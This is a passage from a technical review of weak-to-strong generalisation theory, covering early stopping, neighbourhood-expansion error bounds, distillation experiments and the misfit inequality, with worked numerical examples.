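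In a deep network the features change during training, so the learning speeds are not constant. A similar order appears in deep linear networks, which stack several layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) summarises earlier work showing that these networks learn the strongest links between inputs and outputs first and memorise noisy components late.

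Suppose now that the true value of a component is c and the teacher's value is c + ε. The student's error in that component is

(1 − e^(−λt)) × ε − e^(−λt) × c.

The first term is the part of the teacher's error that the student has already copied, which grows with longer training. The second is the part of the truth that the student has not yet learned, which shrinks. The table follows three students, each with one strong component (λ = 1) and one weak component (λ = 0.01). The true value of the strong component is always 1. The true value of the weak component is 0 in the first two cases and 0.5 in the third.

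| Total squared error | Teacher gives 0.5 instead of 0 in the weak component | Teacher gives 0.5 instead of 1 in the strong component | Teacher is right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Student at t = 1 | 0.135 | 0.468 | 0.380 |
| Student at t = 5 | 0.0006 | 0.253 | 0.226 |
| Student at t = 50 | 0.039 | 0.250 | 0.092 |
| Student at t = 500 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.00001 |

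When the teacher's error lies in the weak component, the student's error at t = 5 is about 400 times smaller than the teacher's, but by t = 500 the student has lost nearly all of that advantage. When the error lies in the strong component, the student never becomes more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher had given 1.5 instead of 0.5, the student would have passed through the correct value on its way up, but the labels would not show when this happened. The last column shows a drawback of stopping early: some of the truth also lies in the weak component, and at t = 5 the student has missed most of it.

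Early stopping thus keeps the student from learning whatever lies in its weak components, whether correct patterns or the teacher's errors. The student improves on the teacher only if the task lies mostly in the strong components and the teacher's errors lie mostly in the weak ones. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students learned label errors much faster when the errors were on the longest examples, since a language model can easily pick up length.

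### A student error as small as the square of the teacher's

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, built a complete example of weak-to-strong generalisation on this mechanism. Their teacher and student are both random-feature networks, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and only the second layer, which combines the first layer's outputs, is trained. The student differs from the teacher only in having many more units. Neither model is pre-trained, so, as Medvedev and colleagues emphasise, the student's larger size is enough to produce the effect.

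The teacher in this setting trains on unlimited true data, and all of its error comes from having too few units. The student then trains by gradient flow on the teacher's outputs, also with unlimited data. If it trained forever, it would reproduce the teacher exactly, so early stopping is essential.

Medvedev and colleagues measure error as a fraction of the size of the true function. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, they proved that the student's error can fall to about the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49. For linear units the power is 2. If the teacher's error is 0.01, these powers give student errors of about 0.001 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. The strong ceiling here is an error of zero, so the PGR measured by error would be about 0.9 and 0.99. They also proved that the student's error cannot fall below three quarters of the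 square of the teacher's.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026) showed in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that ReLU networks can also reach the square, and worked out what happens at other stopping times. Their inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. Each component of a function on the sphere has a degree that measures its complexity. Degree 1 covers straight-line trends, degree 2 covers curvature and interactions between pairs of inputs, and so on. A student needs a training time of roughly d^(k+1) to learn components of degree k, so with 100 input dimensions each additional degree takes about 100 times as long.

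The teacher's error lies mostly in components whose degree is near the limit of what its units can represent. If that limit is well above the degree of the true function, the student has plenty of time to learn the function before it begins to copy the error. Take a true function of degree 2 and a teacher with d⁷ units, whose error is about d^(−5). Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the formulas in the paper give:

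| Highest degree learned when training stops | Training time | Student error | Compared with the teacher's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d² | about 1 | far larger |
| 2 | d³ | d^(−10) | its square |
| 4 | d⁵ | d^(−10) | its square |
| 6 | d⁷ | d^(−7) | its power 1.4 |
| 8 | d⁹ | d^(−5) | about the same |

In this example, the student can train d² times longer than necessary and still reach the square of the teacher's error, so the window for stopping is wide. A smaller teacher leaves a narrower window. The gain also shrinks when the true function mixes components of different degrees. Oliveira and Paquette give an example with a large part of degree 2 and a very small part of degree 4, where the teacher has enough units to learn both. The student could reach the square if the function had only one of these parts. With both, the student has copied some of the teacher's error by the time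 it has learned the degree-4 part, and its lowest error at any stopping time is the teacher's error to the power 5/3.

In a second example, the teacher has too few units to learn the degree-4 part. Its error is still small because that part is small, yet even the best student reduces the error by at most a constant factor. The student can discard the error that the teacher's random units added, but it can't recover the degree-4 part, which is missing from the labels.

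These exponents depend on the assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian variables, and simulations in 8 to 28 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas. A more restrictive assumption for weak-to-strong training in general is that the teacher is fitted to the exact truth and errs only because it has too few units. The student is slow to learn errors of that kind, but it may not be slow to learn the errors of a teacher that has learned a shortcut.

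### Early correction, then damage

Random-feature students can only reweight features they already have. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a student that learns its features and found the same rise and fall in classification. Each input has two patches that carry signals about the class and one patch of noise. Some signals are easy and some are hard. A hard signal can appear with a positive or negative sign and indicates the same class either way. The teacher is linear, so the two signs cancel out and it cannot learn the hard signals.

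In the simulation, 40% of the inputs contain only easy signals, 30% only hard ones, and 30% one of each. The teacher handles every input that has an easy signal and guesses on the rest, which should make it right 85% of the time, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. The mixed inputs make it possible for the student to improve on the teacher. The teacher labels them correctly using the easy signal, and a nonlinear student can learn from those labels what the hard signal means. It can then classify the inputs that have only hard signals.

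With enough data, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorises any noise. Oh and colleagues proved that if training stops at the right moment, the student gives the true answer for every training example, including those the teacher labelled wrongly. At that point it agrees with only about 85% of the teacher's labels. In a run with 20,000 examples, accuracy on new inputs rose to nearly 100% and then declined as the student fitted the remaining labels. In runs of this kind, accuracy on new inputs often settled at about the teacher's level or below.

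Oh and colleagues observed this decline but did not prove it. Their explanation resembles the pulling argument above. Once the student fits the correct labels, those examples stop changing it. The wrong labels on inputs with only hard signals then dominate training, and they train the student against the hard signals it has learned.

A student trained on 75 examples memorised the labels and did about as well as its teacher. A student trained on 2,000 also fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but was still more accurate than the teacher, because the noise it used to memorise the wrong labels had little effect on its answers to new inputs. Early stopping is therefore unnecessary in some settings.

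Oh and colleagues also tested the theory on pairs of MNIST digits, some of which they dimmed to make them hard to recognise. They trained each student for 300 epochs without early stopping:

| Training examples | Teacher | Student | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

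The gain first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks, as the theory predicts for students that train to the end. The evidence is only suggestive, because the standard deviation of the students' scores across runs was 1.2 to 4 points.

### The same curve in language models

Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the GPT-4 family. In reward modelling, when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. When the gap was small, accuracy typically kept rising throughout. Accuracy also rose and then fell on some of the language benchmarks.

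The decline starts before the student has seen any example twice, so the student must be learning the teacher's mistakes as a general pattern, not memorising individual labels. The calculation with strong and weak components describes this case better than the memorisation experiments, because in that calculation the student ends up copying its teacher even with unlimited fresh data.

To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues compared the end of training with the moment at which the student scored highest on true labels:

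| Task | Gain in PGR from stopping at the best moment |
|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | about 15 percentage points |
| Reward modelling | about 5 percentage points |

The researchers call this kind of stopping "cheating" because it relies on true labels, which would be missing in any real use of the method. The figures may also be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. On the language benchmarks, the researchers normally used the teacher's labels to decide when to stop. This did about 10 points worse than the cheating method and so captured only about a third of the possible gain.

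The two-component example shows why a teacher's labels are a poor guide to when to stop training. In the first column of the table, the student is closest to the truth at around t = 5, but its match with the teacher keeps improving beyond t = 500.

In reward modelling, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually around 0.1. Stopping training at the ideal point would add only 5 percentage points, which would still leave the student far below its ceiling. Either the student learns much of the teacher's error as early as it learns the task, or it starts learning the errors before it has trained long enough to learn the task.

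### Errors that do not wait

The early peak is clearest when label errors are random. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, compared several kinds of error on CIFAR-10. With 50% of the labels changed to random other classes, a network with early stopping reached 70.8% accuracy. With 45% of the labels changed, each to one particular neighbouring class, it reached only 60.6%, even though fewer labels were wrong. Errors concentrated on one class all train the network toward the same wrong answer, and here they were nearly as common as the correct labels. When the errors instead depended on features of the image, early stopping still gave 74.7% with 40% of the labels wrong, so errors that depend on the input do not by themselves make early stopping fail.

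Bai and colleagues also found that wrong labels harm the layers nearest the output first, while earlier layers keep improving for longer, so no single stopping time suits every layer. They trained the early layers longest, then froze them and retrained the later ones for fewer epochs. This raised accuracy by 1.8 to 5.1 points in the five settings they compared.

These errors were all artificial. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested the early-learning effect on mistakes from real image searches. They collected search results for 100 everyday classes and 196 car models, and had people check more than 200,000 images for ones that did not match the search term. They then replaced 0% to 80% of the correct training images with mismatched ones that had the same label, and compared the results with those from random label flips at the same rates.

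With random flips, accuracy fell far below its peak by the end of training, and it fell further as the share of wrong labels grew. With search errors it fell much less, and for the car models it barely fell. Jiang and colleagues concluded that networks may not learn patterns first when trained on search errors, and that early stopping may be of little use against them. Yet search errors mostly did less harm than random flips. For networks trained from scratch on the car models, the best accuracy averaged 77.7% with search errors and 53.8% with random flips. For pre-trained networks on the everyday classes, the two figures were nearly equal, at 81.6% and 82.3%.

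A weak teacher's errors differ from these too. A mismatched search result often shows something outside all of the classes, such as a toy instead of the animal, whereas a teacher mislabels ordinary inputs from the task. The study is still a reason not to read too much into the shape of a training curve. Accuracy may hold steady to the end because the wrong labels do little damage at any stage, which is the likelier explanation for the car models given their high scores. It may also hold steady because the student learned the errors along with the task from the start, in which case no earlier version of the student would be better.

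## Consistency between similar inputs: errors the student cannot fit without making others

Early stopping only delays the point at which the student learns the teacher's mistakes. The student may never learn some mistakes, however long it trains, because learning them would require it to get other inputs wrong as well. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses this idea to derive an upper bound on the student's error.

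Lang and colleagues give the example of a teacher that labels film reviews by counting two words. It labels a review favourable if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", unfavourable if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. When a viewer who disliked a film writes that watching it was "an incredible burden", the teacher labels the review favourable. It would have labelled the review correctly if the viewer had written "a horrible burden", which means the same thing. A student that gives both versions the same answer must contradict the teacher on one of them. If a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases, such a student matches more of the teacher's labels by getting all the versions right than by copying the error. Lang and colleagues use the term pseudo-label correction for cases where the student answers correctly on inputs that the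 teacher labelled wrongly.

### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

The argument deals with one true class at a time, such as the unfavourable reviews. Within the class, let G be the inputs that the teacher labels correctly and B those that it labels wrongly, so that B makes up a share α of the class. The theory needs three definitions:

- The neighbourhood N(x) is the set of inputs that count as similar to x. It could contain the paraphrases of x, or all inputs whose internal representation lies within some distance of that of x. The neighbourhood of a set contains the neighbours of all its members.
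- A student f is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbours the same answer. In symbols, r(f, x) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ in N(x)) is the share of neighbours that get a different answer, and f is robust at x if r(f, x) = 0.
- Expansion means that correctly labelled inputs have enough wrongly labelled neighbours. Let V be the part of G on which the student is both correct and robust. Expansion with factor c requires P(N(V) | B) ≥ c × P(V | G), so the share of B with a neighbour in V is at least c times the share of G that lies in V.

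Suppose c is 0.9 and a student is correct and robust on all of G. Then at least 90% of the inputs in B have a neighbour in G, and because the student is robust, it gives each of these inputs the same answer as its neighbour. That answer is right for both, since they belong to the same true class.

The cost of copying follows from the same inequality. Take 1,000 unfavourable reviews of which the teacher mislabels 200, and a student that is robust everywhere. With c = 0.9, the student's options are roughly these:

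| Teacher's errors that the student copies (of 200) | Fewest correct labels it must contradict (of 800) | Total disagreements with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 20 | 0 | 180 |
| 50 | 133 | 283 |
| 100 | 356 | 456 |
| 200 | 800 | 800 |

If the student copies 50 of the teacher's errors, it corrects only 75% of B. It can then be right on at most 0.75 ÷ 0.9 = 83% of G, so it gets at least 133 correctly labelled examples wrong. The student that fits the labels most closely copies only 20 of the teacher's errors and is 98% accurate, compared with 80% for the teacher.

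More data would not remove the last 20 errors, because a student that copies them fits the weak labels better than one that makes no errors. So although the theory allows a student to be far more accurate than its teacher, it is compatible with the finding in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that plain training on weak labels does not converge to the truth.

### The bound on the student's error

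Real students are not robust everywhere, and they don't always find the closest fit. Let D be the share of the class on which the student disagrees with the teacher's label, and ν the share on which it is not robust. Lang and colleagues proved that

student error ≤ [2α ÷ (1 − 2α)] × ν + D + α × (1 − 3c/2),

under three conditions:

- The teacher is wrong on less than half of the class.
- Expansion with factor c holds for every student that the training method could produce, except where V makes up no more than a share q of G. This exempted size q must be below ¾ × (1 − 2α).
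- The share of inputs on which the student either disagrees with the label or is not robust is at most (1 − α + 3cα) ÷ 4.

Take α = 0.2, c = 0.9, D = 0.18 and ν = 0.02. The exempted size must then be below 0.45. Disagreements and non-robust inputs together make up at most 0.20 of the class, well under the limit of 0.335. The bound is

0.667 × 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.013 + 0.18 − 0.07 ≈ 0.12,

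compared with a teacher error of 0.2. Without expansion, the only guarantee would be D + α = 0.38, since every disagreement might be a new mistake. An older bound for learning from rules, by Fu and colleagues, gives 4α(1 − α) = 0.64 for this teacher if it labels every input, so it cannot account for any improvement.

D cannot be much lower than 0.18 here. Even a student that is right on all of G must contradict the teacher on most of B, and with these values of α, c and ν, those contradictions cover at least 17.6% of the class.

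Lang and colleagues also give a tighter but less readable version:

student error ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αν] ÷ (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c ÷ (1 − α + cα).

For the same example, this gives about 0.03. With full expansion (c = 1) and a fully robust student, it simplifies to (D − α) ÷ (1 − 2α), which is also the true error rate we get from the formula for random label flips. In that case, the teacher's errors affect the student just as random noise would, even though they are a fixed function of the input.

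The older method of co-training shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher sorts web pages by topic using only the links that point to them, and its student reads only the words on the pages. If links and words are independent within each topic, the words don't indicate which of a topic's pages the teacher got wrong. A page's neighbours are the pages with the same words but different links. The student is automatically robust because it never sees the links. Blum and Mitchell proved the formula for this case in 1998. Values of c below 1 describe cases where the student can see part of what the teacher's errors depend on.

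### What an exact copy would require

The bound also shows what a student would have to be like to copy its teacher perfectly. Such a student has D = 0 and an error of 0.2, the same as the teacher's. With α = 0.2 and c = 0.9, the first version of the bound becomes

0.2 ≤ 0.667 × ν − 0.07,

so ν would have to be at least 0.405. The bound applies only if ν is at most 0.335, however, so no exact copy can satisfy its conditions. A student that fits every label must therefore be non-robust on more than a third of the class. The mathematics does not forbid this, and a large network may well have the capacity for it. Whether the student corrects errors depends on whether training produces a function that treats neighbours so differently.

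This strict definition of robustness is hard to satisfy, because a single neighbour with a different answer makes an input non-robust. Image classifiers, for example, are known to change their answers after tiny, carefully chosen alterations to the input. Lang and colleagues therefore also proved a version in which an input counts as robust if at most a share η of its neighbours get a different answer. If a student gives different answers to a random input and a random neighbour of that input 1% of the time, then at most 10% of inputs can have more than a tenth of their neighbours answered differently.

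This version needs stronger expansion in return. The neighbourhood of V must still cover enough of B without the share η of connections that enlarges it most. Otherwise the student could predict inconsistently across just those few connections and copy the errors that consistency would have prevented.

### The forerunner in self-training

Lang and colleagues adapted the argument from work on self-training, where a model learns from pseudo-labels that an earlier model produced. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, assumed that every small part of a class has a neighbourhood at least c times its size. Their c is a growth factor and must be above 1, whereas the c in Lang and colleagues' theory compares two shares and is at most 1. They also assumed that few inputs have close neighbours from another class. Their training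 loss penalised the student for giving neighbouring inputs different answers.

If the teacher is wrong on less than a third of each class and the growth factor is above 3, they proved that

student error ≤ [2 ÷ (c − 1)] × teacher error + [2c ÷ (c − 1)] × μ,

where μ is the share of inputs close to another class. With c = 5 and μ = 0, the student makes at most half as many errors as the teacher. If 1% of inputs lie close to another class, the bound rises by 2.5 percentage points.

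Wei and colleagues emphasise that expansion is a property of all possible inputs, not of the training set. Training images are usually too far apart for a mislabelled one to have a close neighbour that could correct it. The researchers searched across the whole range of an image generator's outputs and, for images that a classifier got wrong, found very similar images that it got right. The nearest matches among 100,000 generated training images were much less similar. A student must therefore be consistent on inputs it has never seen, which depends on how the network extrapolates.

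The theory could explain why noise helped in the ImageNet experiments of Xie and colleagues, where the student had to reproduce the teacher's answers from distorted images. Training on distorted images makes the student more consistent, and stronger distortions connect more images to one another. Lang and colleagues dropped the explicit penalty and treated robustness as a property that the student may or may not have after ordinary training. This brings the theory closer to weak-to-strong experiments, which use plain fine-tuning without such a penalty.

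### Inputs that the teacher left unlabelled

Some teachers do not label every input. A rule may not apply to some inputs, or researchers may discard a model's low-confidence labels. Coverage expansion means that the student answers correctly on these inputs too, although it never trained on them.

The neighbourhood argument extends to this case because mistakes on unlabelled inputs show up on labelled ones. Suppose a robust student is wrong on some unlabelled reviews that have correctly labelled neighbours. It must give those neighbours the same wrong answer, and so disagree with their labels. If the unlabelled inputs expand into G with factor c, however small the set of mistakes, the student's error on them is at most

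ν + D ÷ [c(1 − α)],

where ν is now the non-robust share of the unlabelled inputs. With the earlier numbers this is 0.02 + 0.18 ÷ 0.72 = 0.27.

The guarantee becomes much stronger if the unlabelled inputs also expand into B. Every correct answer on an unlabelled input then forces the student to contradict the wrong labels nearby. These disagreements are a sign of success, and the bound can subtract them:

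student error on unlabelled inputs ≤ [1 + α ÷ (1 − 2α)] × ν + (D − cα) ÷ [c(1 − 2α)].

In the example, D equals cα, so the second term is zero and the bound falls to about 0.03. The student then disagrees no more than we would expect from correct answers alone.

### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tested the theory with the two-word teacher on IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews, half of them favourable. The teacher labelled 6% of the reviews. Among those, it was right on 89.5% of the unfavourable reviews and 67.1% of the favourable ones.

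The experiment compared two students, both linear classifiers, that differed only in how the reviews were represented. One received each review as a bag of words, a list of how often each word appears. The other received an embedding from SentenceBERT, a pre-trained language model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

| Accuracy | Teacher | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
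|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable, labelled | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Favourable, labelled | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Unfavourable, unlabelled | no labels | 100% | 85.8% |
| Favourable, unlabelled | no labels | 0% | 74.9% |
| All reviews | | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The bag-of-words student reproduced the teacher. It can do this by putting a large weight on each of the two words and none on the rest, but it then cannot judge reviews that contain neither word. The student called all of those reviews unfavourable. The word counts held enough information for a good classifier, since the same kind of student reached 84.9% when trained on true labels. In the theory's terms, the student was not robust, because replacing one word could reverse its answer without changing the review's meaning.

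The SentenceBERT student could not copy the teacher so easily, because its embeddings depend on the meaning of the whole text. With weak labels on 6% of the reviews, it came within eight points of the 89.4% it reached with true labels.

To measure expansion, the researchers needed neighbours with different labels. They had a language model paraphrase each review without using either of the teacher's words, which produced an unlabelled neighbour. GPT-4 then rewrote the paraphrase to include whichever word would reverse the teacher's original label. A classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases that seemed to have changed sides. The figures for the labelled reviews are the worst values from five training runs:

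| | Unfavourable reviews | Favourable reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For the unfavourable reviews, expansion was high, the bound was less than half the teacher's error, and the student corrected most of the mistakes. For the favourable reviews, expansion was lower and the bound did not guarantee any improvement. The student gained two points on average there, well within the variation between runs, and its worst run was slightly less accurate than the teacher. The theory therefore separated the class where the student reliably improved from the one where it did not, though the evidence is only two classes from one dataset.

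Wei and colleagues' older theory would not have covered both, because it requires the wrongly labelled inputs to expand into the correctly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues calculate that the favourable reviews would need an expansion of at least 0.49, but they measured only 0.32.

For unlabelled reviews, the error bound was 0.37 on unfavourable ones, where the largest error in the five runs was 0.16, and 0.33 on favourable ones, where the largest was 0.29. Both bounds are loose, but they are below the 0.5 error expected from random guessing.

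*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) later applied the correction bound to a very different task, outlining overlapping cell nuclei in brain images. The student made fewer errors than its teacher. The bound was 0.32, and the actual error was 0.17.

### What the check leaves unproved

The factor c has to hold for every student that training could produce, including the one with the worst expansion. Lang and colleagues know of no efficient way to find that student, so they trained five classifiers on different random subsets of the labelled reviews and used the lowest expansion among them. Because a sixth might have had a lower value, the numbers in the table are estimates of the bound, not guarantees. Lang and colleagues also proved that a limited sample of reviews is enough to estimate expansion accurately, but this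 does not help find the worst classifier.

The calculation also left out the term for non-robust inputs. For the unfavourable reviews, the tighter formula multiplies ν by about 0.23, so the bound would stay below the teacher's error unless the student were non-robust on more than about a quarter of these reviews. That margin is comfortable if an input counts as robust when most of its neighbours get the same answer. But that version of the theory requires a stronger form of expansion, and its value can only be lower than the one measured.

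The two-word teacher also fits the theory unusually well. Changing one word in a review can reverse the teacher's label while barely changing the meaning, so many of its errors have correctly labelled paraphrases. A small language model is more likely to give both versions the same label, right or wrong. Its errors could then fill whole neighbourhoods of similar reviews, and a student could copy them without becoming inconsistent. The film-review test cannot establish how much expansion there is between the errors and correct answers of a teacher like GPT-2.

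Later papers have mostly built on expansion without settling this question. *COSMOS* (2026) assumes expansion to analyse models that train on separate devices and exchange only pseudo-labels, and *DC-W2S* (2026) combines training for consistency between neighbours with a filter on the weak labels.

### Are teachers hard to copy?

If the neighbourhood account is right, students should fail to match some of their teacher's errors even when they have the capacity to match them. Experiments by Burns and colleagues fit this prediction. Larger students agreed less with their teachers than smaller students did on the language benchmarks, in chess and in reward modelling. On the language benchmarks, the trend was especially strong for inputs that the teacher had labelled wrongly. It also appeared there when the researchers compared probabilities instead of final answers. They did not stop training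 early for this comparison.

These results do little to explain why larger students copy fewer errors. In a two-choice task, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is correct by definition, so the larger students' lower agreement with the teacher's errors is the same as their higher accuracy on those inputs. Greater consistency between neighbouring inputs or better knowledge of the task before fine-tuning could produce this higher accuracy.

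Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, studied copying more directly. Knowledge distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, usually to compress a large model into a small one. In several of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could represent the teacher's function exactly by using the same weights.

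On the simple task of recognising handwritten digits, a student copied its teacher's errors even though images of the same digit are similar. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 examples, and it was about 85% accurate. After training on the teacher's outputs for several hundred thousand images, the student agreed with it on over 99% of test images and was no more accurate. According to the theory, the teacher's errors must have had too few correctly labelled neighbours, or the student must have been non-robust on many inputs. The same explanation applies to the linear teachers that Burns and colleagues' students could copy almost perfectly.

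On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a student failed to copy its teacher even though both had the same 20-layer architecture. They agreed on only 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000, and a different optimiser did worse.

Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement was nearly 100%. A near-perfect copy therefore existed, but ordinary training from a random start did not reach it. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not change agreement.

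### Consistency or difficult optimisation?

Stanton and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to a student matching its teacher is optimisation, the search for weights that minimise the loss. Difficulty with optimisation alone cannot explain why a student improves on its teacher. Suppose the teacher is 80% accurate on a two-choice task, and the student fails to match a random tenth of its labels. The student then corrects 2% of the answers and gets wrong 8% that the teacher had right, so it ends up six percentage points less accurate. To improve on its teacher, a student must fail to match mainly the labels that are wrong.

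In the distillation experiments, when a 56-layer network learned from another of the same kind, students that matched their teacher less closely were more accurate, and some outperformed the teacher. When the teacher was the combined output of three such networks, students that matched it more closely were slightly more accurate. Students copied imperfectly in both cases, so the difficulty of copying alone does not determine whether the student benefits.

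The neighbourhood account can explain why the labels a student fails to fit might be the wrong ones, since a consistent student cannot fit errors surrounded by correct labels. This account may be compatible with the optimisation account. Lang and colleagues present expansion and robustness as a description of whatever keeps the student from fitting its teacher exactly, whether that is the form of the model or the way it trains. Difficult optimisation could be one reason students stay consistent. But Stanton and colleagues did not measure whether the labels their students failed to match had correctly labelled neighbours, so their results show only that exact copying can fail.

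Their students also differ from those in weak-to-strong experiments. They started from random weights and trained for hundreds of passes, whereas Burns and colleagues' students were extensively pre-trained, then briefly fine-tuned on limited data. Burns and colleagues limit their conclusion to that setting, where it may be hard for pre-trained models to fit the errors of smaller ones.

The neighbourhood account can also explain why Burns and colleagues' students quickly learned errors placed on the longest examples. Paraphrases of a long text tend to be long too, so most neighbours of a wrongly labelled input also had wrong labels, and the student could copy them with little conflict between neighbours. But we would expect the same result if the students learned these errors quickly because length is easy to detect.

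Another of their experiments did not support this account. They had the student model rephrase its training inputs and added a loss term that penalised it for answering the two versions differently. If inconsistency lets students copy errors, this should help, but it did not improve results on the language benchmarks they tried. The students may already have been consistent across rephrasings, or the rephrased inputs may have kept whatever feature misled the teacher. Burns and colleagues also did not fully tune the method, so the negative result is weak evidence.

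A more direct test would replace the correctly labelled neighbours of some wrongly labelled inputs with unrelated examples that are also correctly labelled, keep the errors in the training set, and train the student again. If the neighbourhood account is right, the student should correct fewer of those errors. If it corrects just as many, the corrections more likely come from its pre-training knowledge.

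## Regularisation and differing representations: which part of the teacher's error is passed on

The neighbourhood argument depends on how consistent a student is after training, which nobody can yet calculate for a real network. In a linear model, we can calculate exactly which of the teacher's errors the student learns. Linear models also approximate some fine-tuning, because fine-tuning often changes a large pre-trained model's weights so little that its features stay nearly the same. The approximation has limits, though. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when fine-tuning updated the features than when it only trained a linear layer on top of them.

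### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit.

Each term is an average squared difference over new inputs. The two errors measure how far the student and the teacher each are from the truth, and the misfit measures how far the student is from the teacher.

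Suppose the model has two uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and is described by its pair of weights. The true weights are (1, 0) and the teacher has learned (0.8, 0.5), so the teacher's error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. The student can only use the first feature. Its closest fit to the teacher is (0.8, 0), which has a misfit of 0.5² = 0.25 to the teacher's labels and an error of 0.2² = 0.04 relative to the truth. The student inherits all of the teacher's error on the first feature but none on the second, because it cannot represent the second feature.

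The truth, the teacher and the student form a right-angled triangle here, so the inequality is an equality by Pythagoras's theorem. The proof extends the inequality to any convex class of functions, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. For example, if the student's first weight also had to be at least 0.9, the student would be (0.9, 0), with a misfit of 0.26. Its error would be 0.01, which is below the guaranteed maximum of 0.29 − 0.26 = 0.03.

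The class must also contain the truth, and this is the most important condition. If the truth were (1, 0.5), the same teacher would have an error of only 0.04. The student would still be (0.8, 0) with a misfit of 0.25, but its error would be 0.29 because it would have discarded the second coordinate, which the teacher had right. Misfit therefore measures improvement only if the student can represent everything that matters for the task.

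Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a student whose function class can only approximate the true function. If the best function in the class has an error of ε, the bound gains a term proportional to √ε. When ε is 0.01, this term is a multiple of 0.1, which may cancel the benefit of the misfit. Training on a finite number of pseudo-labels adds further terms that shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

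We can measure misfit without true labels, so we can use the inequality to predict the gain. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. To choose among several teachers, they suggest picking the one with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. This requires an estimate of each teacher's error. A large misfit alone doesn't show that a teacher is good, since a teacher that gives random answers would also have one.

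### The inequality without convexity

Linear functions form a convex class, but classifiers usually do not, because they convert their outputs into probabilities that sum to one. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the convexity condition, and with it the condition that the student's class contains the truth. They average over the randomness in training both models, such as the choice of training examples. For squared error, their result is

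average student error ≤ average teacher error − average misfit + ε,

ε = 2 × √(average student error) × √(average squared distance between the student and its mean teacher).

The mean teacher is the average of all the teachers that could have produced this student. If the student's outputs equal that average, ε is zero and the student's gain equals the full misfit. The student must therefore average out the differences between possible teachers rather than copy the one it was trained on. This condition on what training produces replaces the earlier condition on the shape of the student's class.

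Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in one example. The teacher is a linear model whose weights vary randomly with variance B, and the student is a much wider random-feature model with a weight penalty. There are r pseudo-labels per teacher feature, with r below 1. As the models grow, ε goes to zero and the misfit approaches B(1 − r). With B = 1 and r = 0.6, the student's error in this limit is 0.4 below the teacher's.

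The example is rather favourable to the student because Xu and colleagues keep the total size of the teachers' average weights bounded as the number of features grows. The average teacher's contribution to any prediction therefore shrinks towards zero, so nearly all of what the student fails to copy is random variation, and dropping it can only help the student.

### Teacher variance and the overlap between representations

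A teacher's error has two parts, variance and bias. Variance is the part that would change if the teacher were trained on a different sample. Bias is the part that remains after averaging over training samples, for instance because the teacher lacks a feature that the task needs.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, worked out how much of the variance a student inherits. Their teacher is a linear regression on d_T features, trained on n true labels that contain random noise of variance σ². The student is a linear regression on d_S features, trained on N pseudo-labels. The two sets of features span spaces that overlap in d_both dimensions. With normally distributed features,

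teacher variance = σ² × d_T ÷ (n − d_T − 1)

student variance = σ² × [d_both + (d_S ÷ N) × (d_T − d_both)] ÷ (n − d_T − 1).

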